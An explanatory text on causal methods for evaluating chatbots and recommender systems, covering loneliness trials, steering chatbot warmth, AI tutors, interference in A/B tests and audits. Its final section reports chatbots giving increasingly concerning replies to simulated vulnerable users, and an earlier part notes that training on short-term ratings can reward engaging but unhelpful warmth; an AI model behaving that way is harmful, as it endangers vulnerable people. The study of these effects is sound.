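In chatbot trials, it is easy to confuse what the researchers assigned with what the participants chose. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Loneliness and socialising with other people both fell slightly during the trial. But everyone used a chatbot, so there was no group without one to compare these changes against, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

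Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who used it longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But the trial did not assign how long each person used it. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and adjusting for answers given on the first day cannot correct for that. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companion use to lower well-being through less contact with people, but its participants also chose how much to use the companions.

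Adjusting for time spent can also bias the comparison between assigned conditions. Fang and colleagues report that voice users were less lonely than text users after adjustment for daily minutes. However, the assignment affected those minutes, which averaged 4.4 for text and 5.6 and 6.2 for the two voices. Suppose the type of chatbot has no effect on loneliness, but people having a bad month talk for two minutes longer than others, and a voice adds two minutes for everyone. Text users might then talk for four minutes in an ordinary month and six in a bad one, while voice users talk for six and eight. Among people who talk for six minutes, all the text users are having a bad month and all the voice users an ordinary one, so voice looks beneficial. Comparing everyone by assigned condition, without adjusting for minutes, avoids this bias. A referee of the Bluesky trial raised the same objection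 to adjusting for anything that the assignment could have changed.

Trials with a chatbot-free group can show whether using a chatbot is better than what that group does instead, so the result depends on the alternative. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports on a French trial in which half of 12,365 adults had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the rest carried on as usual. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial at a Canadian university that used two baselines, writing a one-sentence journal entry and texting a fellow student. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day comparison of an AI companion with word games, and *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a wellbeing program for students at several institutions.

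| Trial | Participants | Baseline | Loneliness in the chatbot group |
|---|---|---|---|
| French trial, in Osmonbekov | 12,365 adults | Life as usual | Rose compared with the baseline |
| Student trial, in UBC | 296 students | Journal | No better than the baseline |
| Student trial, in UBC | Same students | Texting a fellow student | Did not fall, while the baseline group's did |
| Companion trial, in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | 183 people | Word games | No overall difference |
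| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Students | Control group | Fell faster than in the baseline |

The trials also differ in their chatbots, instructions and participants, so the baselines do not explain all of the disagreement. The largest trial has the most precise estimate. It also suggests a plausible way that chatbots could cause harm, because the chatbot group ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family in person. But its participants talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to, and the effect on people who seek one out might be better or worse.

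*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that studied choice and assignment together. Participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for five minutes. People who had chosen the AI and were assigned to it rated the conversation more highly than people who talked to a human. Among those who had wanted a human, the AI had no clear advantage on most measures. An automated rating found the AI's replies equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference seems to lie in how people received them. A trial that ignores preferences averages over these two groups, so its result could change if more people came to prefer AI.

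The conversations themselves changed preferences. Afterwards, 70 percent of those assigned to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those assigned to a human. Shi and colleagues then went back to the four-week trial of 981 people, where the share who would choose AI for personal issues had risen from 25.4 to 31.9 percent. Wider changes in attitudes to AI could have contributed to this before-and-after difference. The comparison by assigned topic is stronger evidence. The share rose by 11.6 points among people assigned personal topics and by 9.5 points among those free to choose their topic, and it fell by 1.2 points among those assigned non-personal topics. The groups started at different levels (31.6 percent for personal topics and 20.2 percent for non-personal ones), so the estimate relies on a statistical adjustment.

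This is another example of path dependence, like the followed accounts on X. A chatbot that makes people more likely to choose chatbots also affects how much they will use one later, and a study that starts with established users will miss that initial shift.

### Randomising how friendly a chatbot is

Researchers can assign people to AI behaviour that may cause emotional attachment, though they cannot easily assign the attachment itself. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind with 2,028 adults in the UK, who talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The team found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as expressing emotion or claiming personal experiences. They added or subtracted multiples of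 this direction to produce five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm.

Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones increased people's sadness at the end of a conversation by 6 points out of 100 and their intention to seek AI companionship by nearly 6 points. The effects were largest for a moderately warm model. After a month, the warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The confidence interval for emotional health was 0.05 standard deviations either way.

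The trial also randomised the topic. People who discussed emotional issues ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). This could mean that emotional conversations did harm or that political ones helped. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the AI only once. The political group had improved relative to them and the emotional group had not, which suggests that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than being harmed. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the month-long and single-conversation studies, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between topics.

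### The same kind of tutor in different classrooms

People encounter a policy through whoever introduces it, and three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 had very different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of the company's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Stronger students gained the most. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The learning site Khan Academy led to small gains there, which were similar with and without an AI tutor that students seldom used. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, compared sections of the same university courses in the United States, across 30 instructors, and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37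 standard deviations.

In Tennessee, low use limits what the trial can show about the tutor itself. If a tutor raised a regular user's score by 0.26 standard deviations and one student in ten used it regularly, the average effect of providing it would be 0.026. By the formula above, detecting that effect would take a hundred times as many students as detecting an effect of 0.26. The smaller effect is still the right figure for a school district that plans to offer the tutor and let students decide whether to use it.

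The Sierra Leone trial tested the tutor together with teachers who led its use. Its result does not show how much the tutor would achieve if students used it alone, or how much the teachers' extra attention to maths contributed. The three trials do not establish that teacher-led use made the difference, because the products, ages, subjects and outcomes differed too, and nobody randomised which setting had teacher-led use. A trial could test this directly by giving every class the same tutor and randomly choosing the classes in which teachers lead the sessions.

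### Effects that take years

Most of these trials lasted between two weeks and six months. Some effects of a policy, such as a gradual loss of friends or a change in political outlook, could take longer to appear. A company can measure these with a long-term holdout, a random group of users who stay on an older policy, or go without the system, for a year or more while everyone else gets each update. This can reveal a slow trend that comparisons between successive updates would miss.

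A holdout works only if the company can still measure outcomes for everyone it assigned. Suppose the evening app has no effect on mood, and half of the people in each group are well after a year. Its messages irritate 20 of every 100 users, all of them unwell, and those 20 delete the app and stop rating their mood. Of the 80 who remain, 50 (62.5 percent) are well, compared with 50 percent in the holdout. The app appears to have helped only because unwell users stopped rating their mood. In the X trial, people who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who did not (22.7 percent against 20.9), so Gauthier and colleagues had to calculate how much this could have changed their results.

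The baseline policy can also become outdated. A feed ranker frozen in January may rank December's news poorly, so a growing gap between it and the current policy could reflect the old ranker's decline. Because of path dependence, the choice of whom to hold out matters too. Taking the system away from existing users is an "off" test. To learn the effect of ever having used the system, a company has to hold out a random share of new users from the day they join. Holding people out for years may also deny them a policy that helps them, or expose everyone else to one that does harm.

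The quicker option is to use a surrogate, a short-term measure that stands in for the long-term outcome. An analyst uses older records to calculate h(s), the average long-term outcome among people whose short-term measure was s. The predicted long-term effect of a new policy is then

E[h(S) | new policy] − E[h(S) | baseline]

where S is the short-term measure in the trial. Suppose that among the app's earlier users, 70 percent of those in a fair mood after one week were well a year later, compared with 40 percent of those in a low mood. If a new policy raises the share in a fair mood after one week from 50 to 60 percent, the predicted share who are well after a year rises from 55 to 58 percent.

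The calculation assumes that the new policy affects the long-term outcome only through mood in the first week, and that first-week mood predicts later health as accurately now as it did in the older records. If the new messages also lead people to see less of their friends, perhaps only 65 percent of those with a fair first week will be well a year later. The share who are well would then be 55 percent, and the policy would have no effect. Randomising the policy does not prevent this error, because the trial ends before seeing less of their friends has harmed people's health.

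Several surrogates would have failed in the chatbot trials. In the UBC trial, students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot than after writing in a journal, but they were no less lonely two weeks later. The French participants enjoyed conversations that left them lonelier. In the first session of Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Using several short-term measures, such as mood and time spent with friends, makes the assumption more plausible. A company can also check past predictions against a long-term holdout.

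A surrogate that has passed such a check can still fail for the next policy, especially if that policy is trained on it. Kirk and colleagues note that developers typically train chatbots on users' preferences in single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. Training then favours any behaviour that raises the short-term rating, even if it does nothing for the user a month later, so the rating may no longer predict the long-term outcome as it did in older records.

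## Experiments in which the groups affect each other

The trials in the previous section compare people who had a policy with people who did not. This comparison works only if the policy does not affect the results of the group without it. Statisticians call such an effect interference.

Suppose the evening app recommends a weekly support group with 100 places, and 200 users want a place. A random half of them get a new recommender that alerts them sooner. They take 60 of the places and the other users take 40, so the test shows a gain of 20 percentage points in the share of users who get a place. But if all 200 users had the new recommender, only 100 would get a place, the same number as under the old one.

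Randomisation made the two groups alike at the start. However, the control group's 40 percent does not show what would happen without the new recommender, because the treated users took ten places that would otherwise have gone to the control group.

A company deciding whether to release a policy needs the global treatment effect:

E[Y | everyone has the new policy] − E[Y | everyone has the old policy]

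Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* that under interference, no participant shows what would happen if everyone or no one were treated, because each shares the system with a mixture of treated and untreated people. The 20 points measure the advantage of having the new recommender while half of the other users lack it.

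### Social contact and scarce capacity

Interference through friends often makes a policy look weaker than it is. Suppose messages raise the share of fair evenings by 10 points for the person who receives them, and by another 4 points if all of that person's friends receive them too. Giving messages to everyone then adds 14 points. In a test that treats a random half of users, people in both groups have about half of their friends treated. The treated users gain 12 points and the control users gain 2, so the measured effect is 10 points instead of 14.

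Scarce capacity tends to exaggerate an effect, as the support group did. Farias, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Markovian Interference in Experiments*, study this with a model of rental homes. A small version of the model has one home and one customer a day. If the home is free, the customer books it with probability 0.4 under the old recommender and 0.6 under the new one. If the home is occupied, the customer can't book it, and it has a 0.5 chance of being free the next day.

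About 22 percent of customers book if everyone gets the old recommender, and about 27 percent if everyone gets the new one. If a coin flip decides which recommender each customer gets, the home is free half the time, and 30 percent of customers with the new recommender book, compared with 20 percent of those with the old one. The test therefore shows a gain of 10 percentage points when the true gain is about 5. The difference between the groups includes every extra booking but not the bookings lost when later customers find the home full, because those customers are equally likely to be in either group.

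The exaggeration grows with demand. For a small change in the booking probability, the test's estimate is roughly twice the true effect if the home is full half the time, and five times if it is full 80 percent of the time. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work at LinkedIn in which the bias reached 230 percent of the effect in tests whose two groups shared a budget.

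### Policies trained on each other's data

Two recommenders can interfere with each other even if their users never meet or compete. Companies usually train both versions in a test on one combined log. Such a log can confound a model, as an earlier section explained. It can also let each version learn things from the other's data that it would not have learned from its own, an effect Brennan and colleagues call symbiosis bias.

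Brennan and colleagues found signs that the groups affected each other in a live test on a large recommender system. In the test, 25 percent of countries received an algorithm that promoted recently published content. Users in the other countries also began to watch more recent content, and the increase was larger in countries whose tastes overlapped more with those of the treated countries. The shared system probably learned from treated users' choices which new items were good. This evidence comes from comparing countries before and during the test, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a rigorous estimate of how much bias country-level assignment removes.

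Sharing data can even make the worse algorithm look better in a test. Suppose version A of the evening app always sends the kind of message with the best average result so far, while version B sometimes tries the other kind. If A ran alone, a few unlucky results early on could lead it to abandon the better kind for good. With a shared log, the results of B's trials correct this mistake. B's users receive the less effective messages sent in those trials, so A gets better results than B in the test, even though it would do worse than B if each ran alone.

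In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove this for several simple learning algorithms. They measure regret, the reward an algorithm loses compared with always making the best choice. The regret of an algorithm like A grows in proportion to the number of decisions when it runs alone, but stays below a fixed limit when it shares data with an algorithm that explores enough. On average, the test then makes the worse algorithm look better. If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, sharing data does not change which one looks better.

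They also propose a check for companies to make while gradually releasing a new version. If moving more users to the apparent winner makes average results across all users worse, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm. The evidence for this check is theoretical, and the proofs concern algorithms much simpler than a commercial recommender.

### When the platform chooses who sees each version

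In a typical test of two advertisements, the platform randomly decides which ad each user is eligible to see. Its delivery algorithm then chooses which of the eligible users see each ad. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) studies the resulting "divergent delivery", in which each ad reaches a different mix of people. This can happen even if the users in one group don't affect those in the other, because the algorithm undoes the balance that randomisation created.

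In a live test in 2018 that helped the City of Detroit recruit staff, Facebook's algorithm showed different ads to different mixes of men and women. The test had 14 ads and reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2 percent of those who saw ads for a domestic violence officer, but 47.4 percent of those who saw ads for a patrol officer. An analyst could adjust for gender, which the platform reported, but the algorithm also uses many traits that the platform does not report, and these may matter more.

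A numerical example from Braun and Schwartz shows how the wrong ad can win. The audience consists of "poets" and "quants", and an ad's lift is the increase in responses it causes.

| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Lift among poets | 12 | 8 |
| Lift among quants | 31 | 29 |
| Quants' share of those who see the ad | 42% | 74% |
| Overall lift | 20 | 24 |

The Words ad works better for both kinds of people, but the Numbers ad has the higher overall lift because it mostly reaches quants, who respond more to either ad. This is Simpson's paradox again, in a supposedly randomised test. If quants made up 57 percent of the viewers of both ads, the lifts would be 23 for Words and 20 for Numbers.

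Some tests include a holdout, a random group of people whom the algorithm selected for an ad but who do not see it. A holdout gives a fair estimate of each ad's lift among the people it reached, but the two lifts are still not comparable because the ads reached different people.

Divergent delivery is common on Meta's platforms. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 live tests that compared ads and 3,204 that compared an ad with a holdout. They measured differences between the groups in age, gender and other traits, including the 72 numbers Meta's ad system uses to summarise each user. These differences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations in 22 percent of cases in the tests that compared ads, and in 0.16 percent of cases in the holdout tests.

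Several of the paper's authors work for Meta and own its stock. The paper argues that divergent delivery is intentional and useful, because an advertiser wants to know how an ad will perform with its actual targeting. That is a legitimate estimand, but it is the combined effect of the ad and the delivery policy. A psychologist testing whether emotional language persuades people better than rational language needs the effect of the words alone. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), a summary of Braun and Schwartz's work, likewise objects to people presenting such results as if they came from balanced experiments, rather than to the tests themselves.

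Advertisers can reduce the imbalance by giving both ads the same objective, audience, budget, bidding strategy and placement. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of imbalance in tests with these settings, but only three of the 181,890 tests qualified, and a search of two years of records added 17 more. Burtch and colleagues do not claim that the settings always remove the imbalance.

### Randomising clusters of connected people

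Experimenters usually handle social contact by randomising whole clusters, such as towns or schools, so that most of a person's friends are under the same policy as that person. Suppose 80 percent of each user's friends live in the same town, and a coin flip for each town decides whether everyone there gets messages. On average, 90 percent of a treated user's friends are then also treated, compared with 10 percent of a control user's friends. In the example above, treated users gain 13.6 points and control users gain 0.4. The estimated effect is therefore 13.2 points, which is much closer to the true 14 than the 10 points from randomising individuals.

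In Brennan and colleagues' model for recommenders, the remaining bias is also proportional to the share of influence that crosses cluster boundaries. If that share is a fifth, a fifth of the original bias remains. Two users of a recommender belong in the same cluster if they watch similar things, even if they have never met. The platform has to infer these links from past behaviour, and poor clusters remove little of the bias.

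Clustering also makes the estimate noisier, because people in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes. If 10,000 people live in 100 towns of equal size, and outcomes within a town have a correlation of 0.05, a trial that randomises by town is about as informative as one that randomises 1,700 unconnected people.

### Isolating both sides of a market

On a video platform, creators compete for the same viewers, and there may be no natural clusters. The platform can create separate markets by randomly assigning both creators and viewers to treatment or control, then showing viewers only videos by creators in their own group. This prevents competition between the two groups, but gives every viewer fewer videos to choose from.

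Shen and colleagues at Snap measured this loss in a live experiment. The comparison group was 10 percent of viewers, who could see new and little-known content from 70 percent of creators. Another 10 percent of viewers could see such content from only 10 percent of creators. They spent 12.3 percent less time on it than the comparison group and watched 19.0 percent fewer of its stories to the end. In a smaller market, with 2 percent of viewers and 2 percent of creators, viewing time for such content was 29.8 percent lower. Every group had the same policy, so the design itself caused these losses. The effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

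When both halves of a test have equally thin catalogues, most of this loss cancels out of the comparison. But the result then describes how the new policy works with a thin catalogue, which may differ from how it would work after release. Shen and colleagues also explain why a bigger platform may not solve the problem. A viewer mostly cares about the best few videos on offer. If exceptionally good matches are common enough, keeping a fraction p of the catalogue reduces the quality of the best match by about

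1 − p^(1/α)

where a smaller α means that exceptional matches are more common. The size of the platform does not appear in the formula. With the α that fits their data on viewing time, each half of the test would need 47 percent of all creators and viewers to keep the loss below 5 percent. For watching stories to the end it would need 62 percent, which is impossible with two halves. The formula is only a rough guide for very small markets, as it predicted a 21 percent loss of viewing time in the 2 percent market.

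### Switching the whole system over time

A switchback experiment runs one policy across the whole system for a period, then chooses the next period's policy at random, instead of dividing people into groups. Ride-hailing companies use this design because all the drivers and passengers in a city share one market. A new pricing rule for some drivers would change how many passengers are left for the others.

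The difficulty is carryover, in which one period's policy affects results in later periods. Raising prices at five o'clock may still affect where drivers are at six. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) deals with this by using a period's result only if the same policy has been running for long enough. If carryover lasts two hours, the six o'clock result counts only if the same policy also ran during the four and five o'clock hours. Flipping the coin more often gives more independent comparisons but makes such runs rarer.

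They prove that, under their assumptions, the best compromise is to flip a fair coin about once every carryover period and to make the first and last blocks twice as long as the others. For a 12-hour experiment with a two-hour carryover, the coin is flipped at the start of hours 1, 5, 7 and 9. In a simulation with 120 periods, this schedule had a worst-case variance of 26.8, compared with 33.7 for flipping the coin every period.

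Experimenters seldom know how long carryover lasts. The next table shows results from simulations in which it lasted two periods and the true effect was 3.

| Carryover that the experimenter assumed | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 periods | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 periods | 3.0 | 11.9 |

When the assumed carryover was too short, the estimate missed a third of the effect, and its low variance made it look more reliable. Assuming too long a carryover caused no bias but increased the variance by half. Even with the correct assumption, the standard error was about 2.8, almost as large as the effect, so 120 periods would be too few to detect it reliably. Bojinov and colleagues suggest running two experiments with different assumptions and testing whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

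One way to get more data is to run switchbacks in several cities at once, with separate coin flips in each. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops this design. *Minimax Optimal Design with Spillover and Carryover Effects* (2025) considers the case where the units also affect each other.

Switchbacks work better for studying prices than friendships or opinions. According to Bojinov and colleagues, the effect of a temporary price rise on a ride-hailing platform typically fades within an hour or two. In the X trial, by contrast, people who found accounts through the algorithm kept following them after it was turned off. If the feed switched every day, those accounts would still appear on chronological days and hide much of the algorithm's effect. Switching also fails to separate the effects of two policies that learn from the same log, because the second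 policy can use on Tuesday whatever the first learned on Monday.

### Separating the training data

The direct remedy for symbiosis bias is to train each version only on data from its own users, but each version then learns from less data than it would have after release. If one version needs more data than the other, or has fewer users in the test, it will look worse than it is. A company can avoid the second problem by making the two test groups the same size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis.

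Brennan and colleagues compared the remedies in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, an ordinary test overstated nearly tenfold how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations. Clustering users, separating the data, and isolating both users and items all reduced this bias. With the main settings, isolation reduced it most and clustering least. However, separating data or items sometimes introduced a bias in the opposite direction. Clustering did not, but its estimates were less precise.

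The advertising company Dable recently proposed sharing only some of the data. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) is about automated auctions, where a model chooses an ad and bids for the chance to show it. The log contains only the auctions that the company won. A new model trained on the old model's log therefore learns from ads it might not have chosen and auctions it might have lost.

Their filter keeps an entry from the old model's log only if the new model would have ranked the same ad highly and would not have bid much less. With 30 ads to choose from, for example, it might require that the new model rank the ad in its top three and bid more than 80 percent of what the old model bid. Looser limits keep more data but increase bias.

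Oh and colleagues tested the filter against a reference model trained without interference. In a live deployment, models trained on filtered data stayed closer to the reference on measures such as click rate and cost per click than models trained on all the data or only on their own data. The best limits varied between settings, so a company would have to find its own.

### Correcting for shared state

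An analyst can also keep an ordinary randomised test and correct the estimate. Farias and colleagues treat the shared resource as the state of a Markov decision process. In the rental example, the state is whether the home is available. They call the problem Markovian interference because each customer's treatment affects later customers only by changing this state.

Off-policy evaluation can in principle estimate the global effect without bias, since the test is a third policy that mixes the old and new ones. But the estimate becomes extremely noisy when there are many possible states. Farias and colleagues therefore propose the Differences-in-Q's estimator, which replaces each customer's immediate reward with a Q-value that also includes the effect on later rewards. It calculates these Q-values for the mixed policy that ran during the test.

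In the example with one home, a free home is worth half a booking more than a full one, because it has a 0.5 chance of being booked today, a full one has none, and both are equally likely to be free tomorrow. Each booking made now therefore loses half a booking later, so it counts as half. The new recommender adds 10 bookings per 100 customers in the test, which gives a corrected effect of 5 points, compared with a true effect of 5.05.

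The table compares the estimators in the full rental model, where δ is the change in the booking probability and N is the number of homes.

| Estimator | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | Proportional to δ | Does not grow with N |
| Unbiased off-policy evaluation | None | Grows exponentially with N |
| Differences-in-Q's | At most proportional to δ² | Grows in proportion to N |

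Halving δ cuts both the true effect and the bias of the plain comparison by about half, but it cuts the bound on the bias of Differences-in-Q's to a quarter. The method therefore works best for small changes, which are also the most common in company tests.

The supporting results come from simulations, not live platforms. In a simulated market of 5,000 homes with a true effect of 1.5 percent, Differences-in-Q's had the lowest bias of the methods tested and a variance similar to that of a design that randomises both customers and homes. Farias and colleagues also used real taxi data to build a simulator of ride-hailing in Manhattan, and tested three changes to how it assigned drivers. The true effects were 0.5, −0.9 and −4.6 percent, and only Differences-in-Q's estimated the correct sign for all three. However, randomising both customers and homes can do better when demand far exceeds supply.

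The correction requires a record of the shared state, or a good summary of it. A rental company can count its free homes, and a support group its free places. It is much harder to record how a user's friends feel, or everything that a recommender has learned from other people. The theory also assumes that the system's starting point soon stops affecting it, so it offers little help with effects that build up over months.

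## Natural experiments, outside audits and checks against trials

Most of the trials described so far required the power to randomise a policy, which usually belongs to the company that runs it. Outsiders often have to find a comparison that nobody planned. A natural experiment is an event that changes who has a policy, or which version they have, for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

### Staggered launches

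When a company launches a tool in some countries before others, the countries still waiting can serve as a baseline. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between the countries and any change that is equal in all of them. It requires parallel trends, meaning that without the launch the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Suppose the evening app launches in Canada in March and has no effect, but longer days raise the share of fair evenings from 60 to 71 percent. In Australia, where the app is not yet available, shorter days lower the share from 60 to 54 percent. The estimated effect is then 17 percentage points, which is further from the true effect of zero than the 11 points from a plain before-and-after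 comparison.

Change.org, a petition website, provided a better case in 2023. It gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description, and gave it to Australians eleven weeks later. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used Australia as the control. They first checked that the countries had followed parallel trends for 65 weeks before the company began testing the tool, long enough to include the same season a year earlier.

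Access to the tool lengthened the median petition by 54 words, or 49 percent, and made petitions more similar to each other, but it did not make them more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3, so a large improvement is unlikely. Poor drafting does not seem to be the reason, because independent raters judged petitions drafted with access to be better written and more persuasive on average. If readers sign only a limited number of petitions, a better draft may draw signatures away from other petitions without raising the total. A comparison of whole countries includes this competition, which a trial that randomised individual writers would miss.

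Like an intention-to-treat effect, the estimate measures the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not writers used it. With a classifier they built, Corpus and colleagues estimated that writers used the tool for over half of the petitions they wrote with access to it. Some people also used chatbots elsewhere, but this would bias the comparison only if that use changed differently in Australia.

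With only one control country, an event there can look like an effect of the tool. Australia held a national referendum less than two weeks into the comparison, which may have changed what Australians petitioned about. A second analysis included New Zealand and India and used a synthetic control, a weighted average of untreated places that matches the treated ones before the launch. Its results were similar, which makes the referendum a less likely explanation.

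Some launches reach every country at about the same time. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) therefore studies the release of ChatGPT by comparing words instead of countries. For a word that ChatGPT favours, it uses other words with a similar history to estimate how often people would have said it if ChatGPT had never been released. This assumes that the release did not affect the comparison words, but ChatGPT may have changed speech in general. The study reduces this interference by excluding close synonyms and using only comparison words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, but it cannot rule the interference out.

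### Outages, bans and removed features

An outage shows the effect of suddenly losing a system only if the timing of the outage is unrelated to the outcome. If the evening app's servers fail because thousands of people open it after terrible news, moods will be low that night whether or not the missing messages had any effect.

Even an outage at a random time measures only the effect of a short interruption. In an earlier example, a person had come to rely on nightly messages and was worse off than they would have been without the app. A one-night outage would lower their mood by a point, so the app would look beneficial even though its policy had harmed them.

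People also find ways around an interruption. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizeable but short-lived fall in output after Italy blocked ChatGPT that year. Its data on the use of Tor, software that hides where a connection comes from, suggest that Italians soon got past the block. The study therefore measured the effect of the ban, which is smaller than the effect of losing ChatGPT.

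*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known removal of a feature, which involved Replika, a chatbot that many users treat as a friend or romantic partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. The chatbot, which used to flirt back, now replied "let's change the subject". On March 24, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

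De Freitas and colleagues compared posts in Replika's online community before and after the removal. The share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 percent, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). A fivefold rise right after the change is hard to explain by the season or a slow trend. However, news of the regulator's order was also spreading at the time, and the age checks were new. The company may also have adjusted its filters several more times, though De Freitas and colleagues report signs that the first update had the largest impact. Moderators also posted links to suicide prevention hotlines, which may have prompted others to write about their own mental health.

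The figure counts posts, so a small number of distressed people who wrote repeatedly could account for much of the rise. Two further comparisons would strengthen the causal claim. Posts about a rival companion app over the same weeks would show whether the news alone had an effect. Posts by users who got the old version back in late March could be compared before and after, since their distress should then have fallen. Neither comparison could show whether these users would have been better off never using Replika, because the removal, like turning off X's algorithm, tested the effect on people the product had already changed.

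### Automated accounts that copy real users

Outsiders can also create accounts and record how a policy treats them. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* that what such an audit shows depends on what the auditor changes and measures. Changing the recommendations and measuring people's ratings shows how people respond to the system, while changing an account's behaviour and measuring the recommendations shows how the system responds to people. Automated accounts are useful only for the second kind of audit, because they have no opinions to influence.

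Earlier audits of YouTube used bots that followed fixed rules, such as always clicking on a recommended video. The audits found politically biased recommendations, but could not show what a similar person would have watched by choice. Studies of real viewing records had data on people's choices but not on the recommendations.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two approaches. They took sequences of 120 videos that real Americans had watched in 2021 and 2022. For each sequence, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's remaining 60 videos. The other three switched to a rule, which was to play the top video in the sidebar, a random video from the sidebar or a random video from the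 homepage. Each video had a partisanship score based on its channel. The difference

partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

is positive if the person's own path was more partisan than the one that the recommendations alone would have produced. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call this difference the user's preference.

The experiment covered 125 histories, mostly from heavy viewers of far-right content, who are rare in the population. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. It also grew after a person had watched several far-right videos in quick succession. Such bursts predict more partisan viewing later, and this result suggests that this is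 because the person's preferences have changed, not because the recommender overreacts.

In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to the viewing history of someone who watched moderate content. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 videos from the new history. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after a long far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

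These findings are good evidence against the claim that passively following YouTube's recommendations leads people to extreme content, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019. They are weaker evidence about what people would watch if YouTube had no recommender. Suppose that each time a user opens the homepage, it shows 15 videos, one of them extreme, and the user always picks that one. A bot that chooses at random will pick it only one time in 15, and under this design the difference counts as the user's preference. But the user might never have found those videos without the homepage. The real histories also include videos people found through recommendations, so "preference" includes some of the recommender's past influence.

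Other limits were that the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days and copied only desktop viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues do not think the speed altered the recommendations much, but they could not rule it out.

### Replaying a conversation with one message changed

As an earlier section explained, randomly assigning people to chatbots does not identify the effect of a single message. With a simulated user, a researcher can copy a conversation up to any point and continue it in two ways.

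In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) audited nine chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that their makers have since replaced. A language model played users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. This produced 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A second model rated how concerning each reply was from 1 to 10, and the ratings tended to rise as conversations went on.

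The researchers then went back to the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more. In one test, they replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer version, and the chatbot's new replies were less concerning than replies to the original message. In the other test, they replaced only the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one. The chatbot's next reply was also less concerning, and a difference of about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale remained over the next five turns. The two branches were identical up to the changed message, so the change caused the average difference between them. However, the rating model read the altered message as context, which may have affected its scores for later replies.

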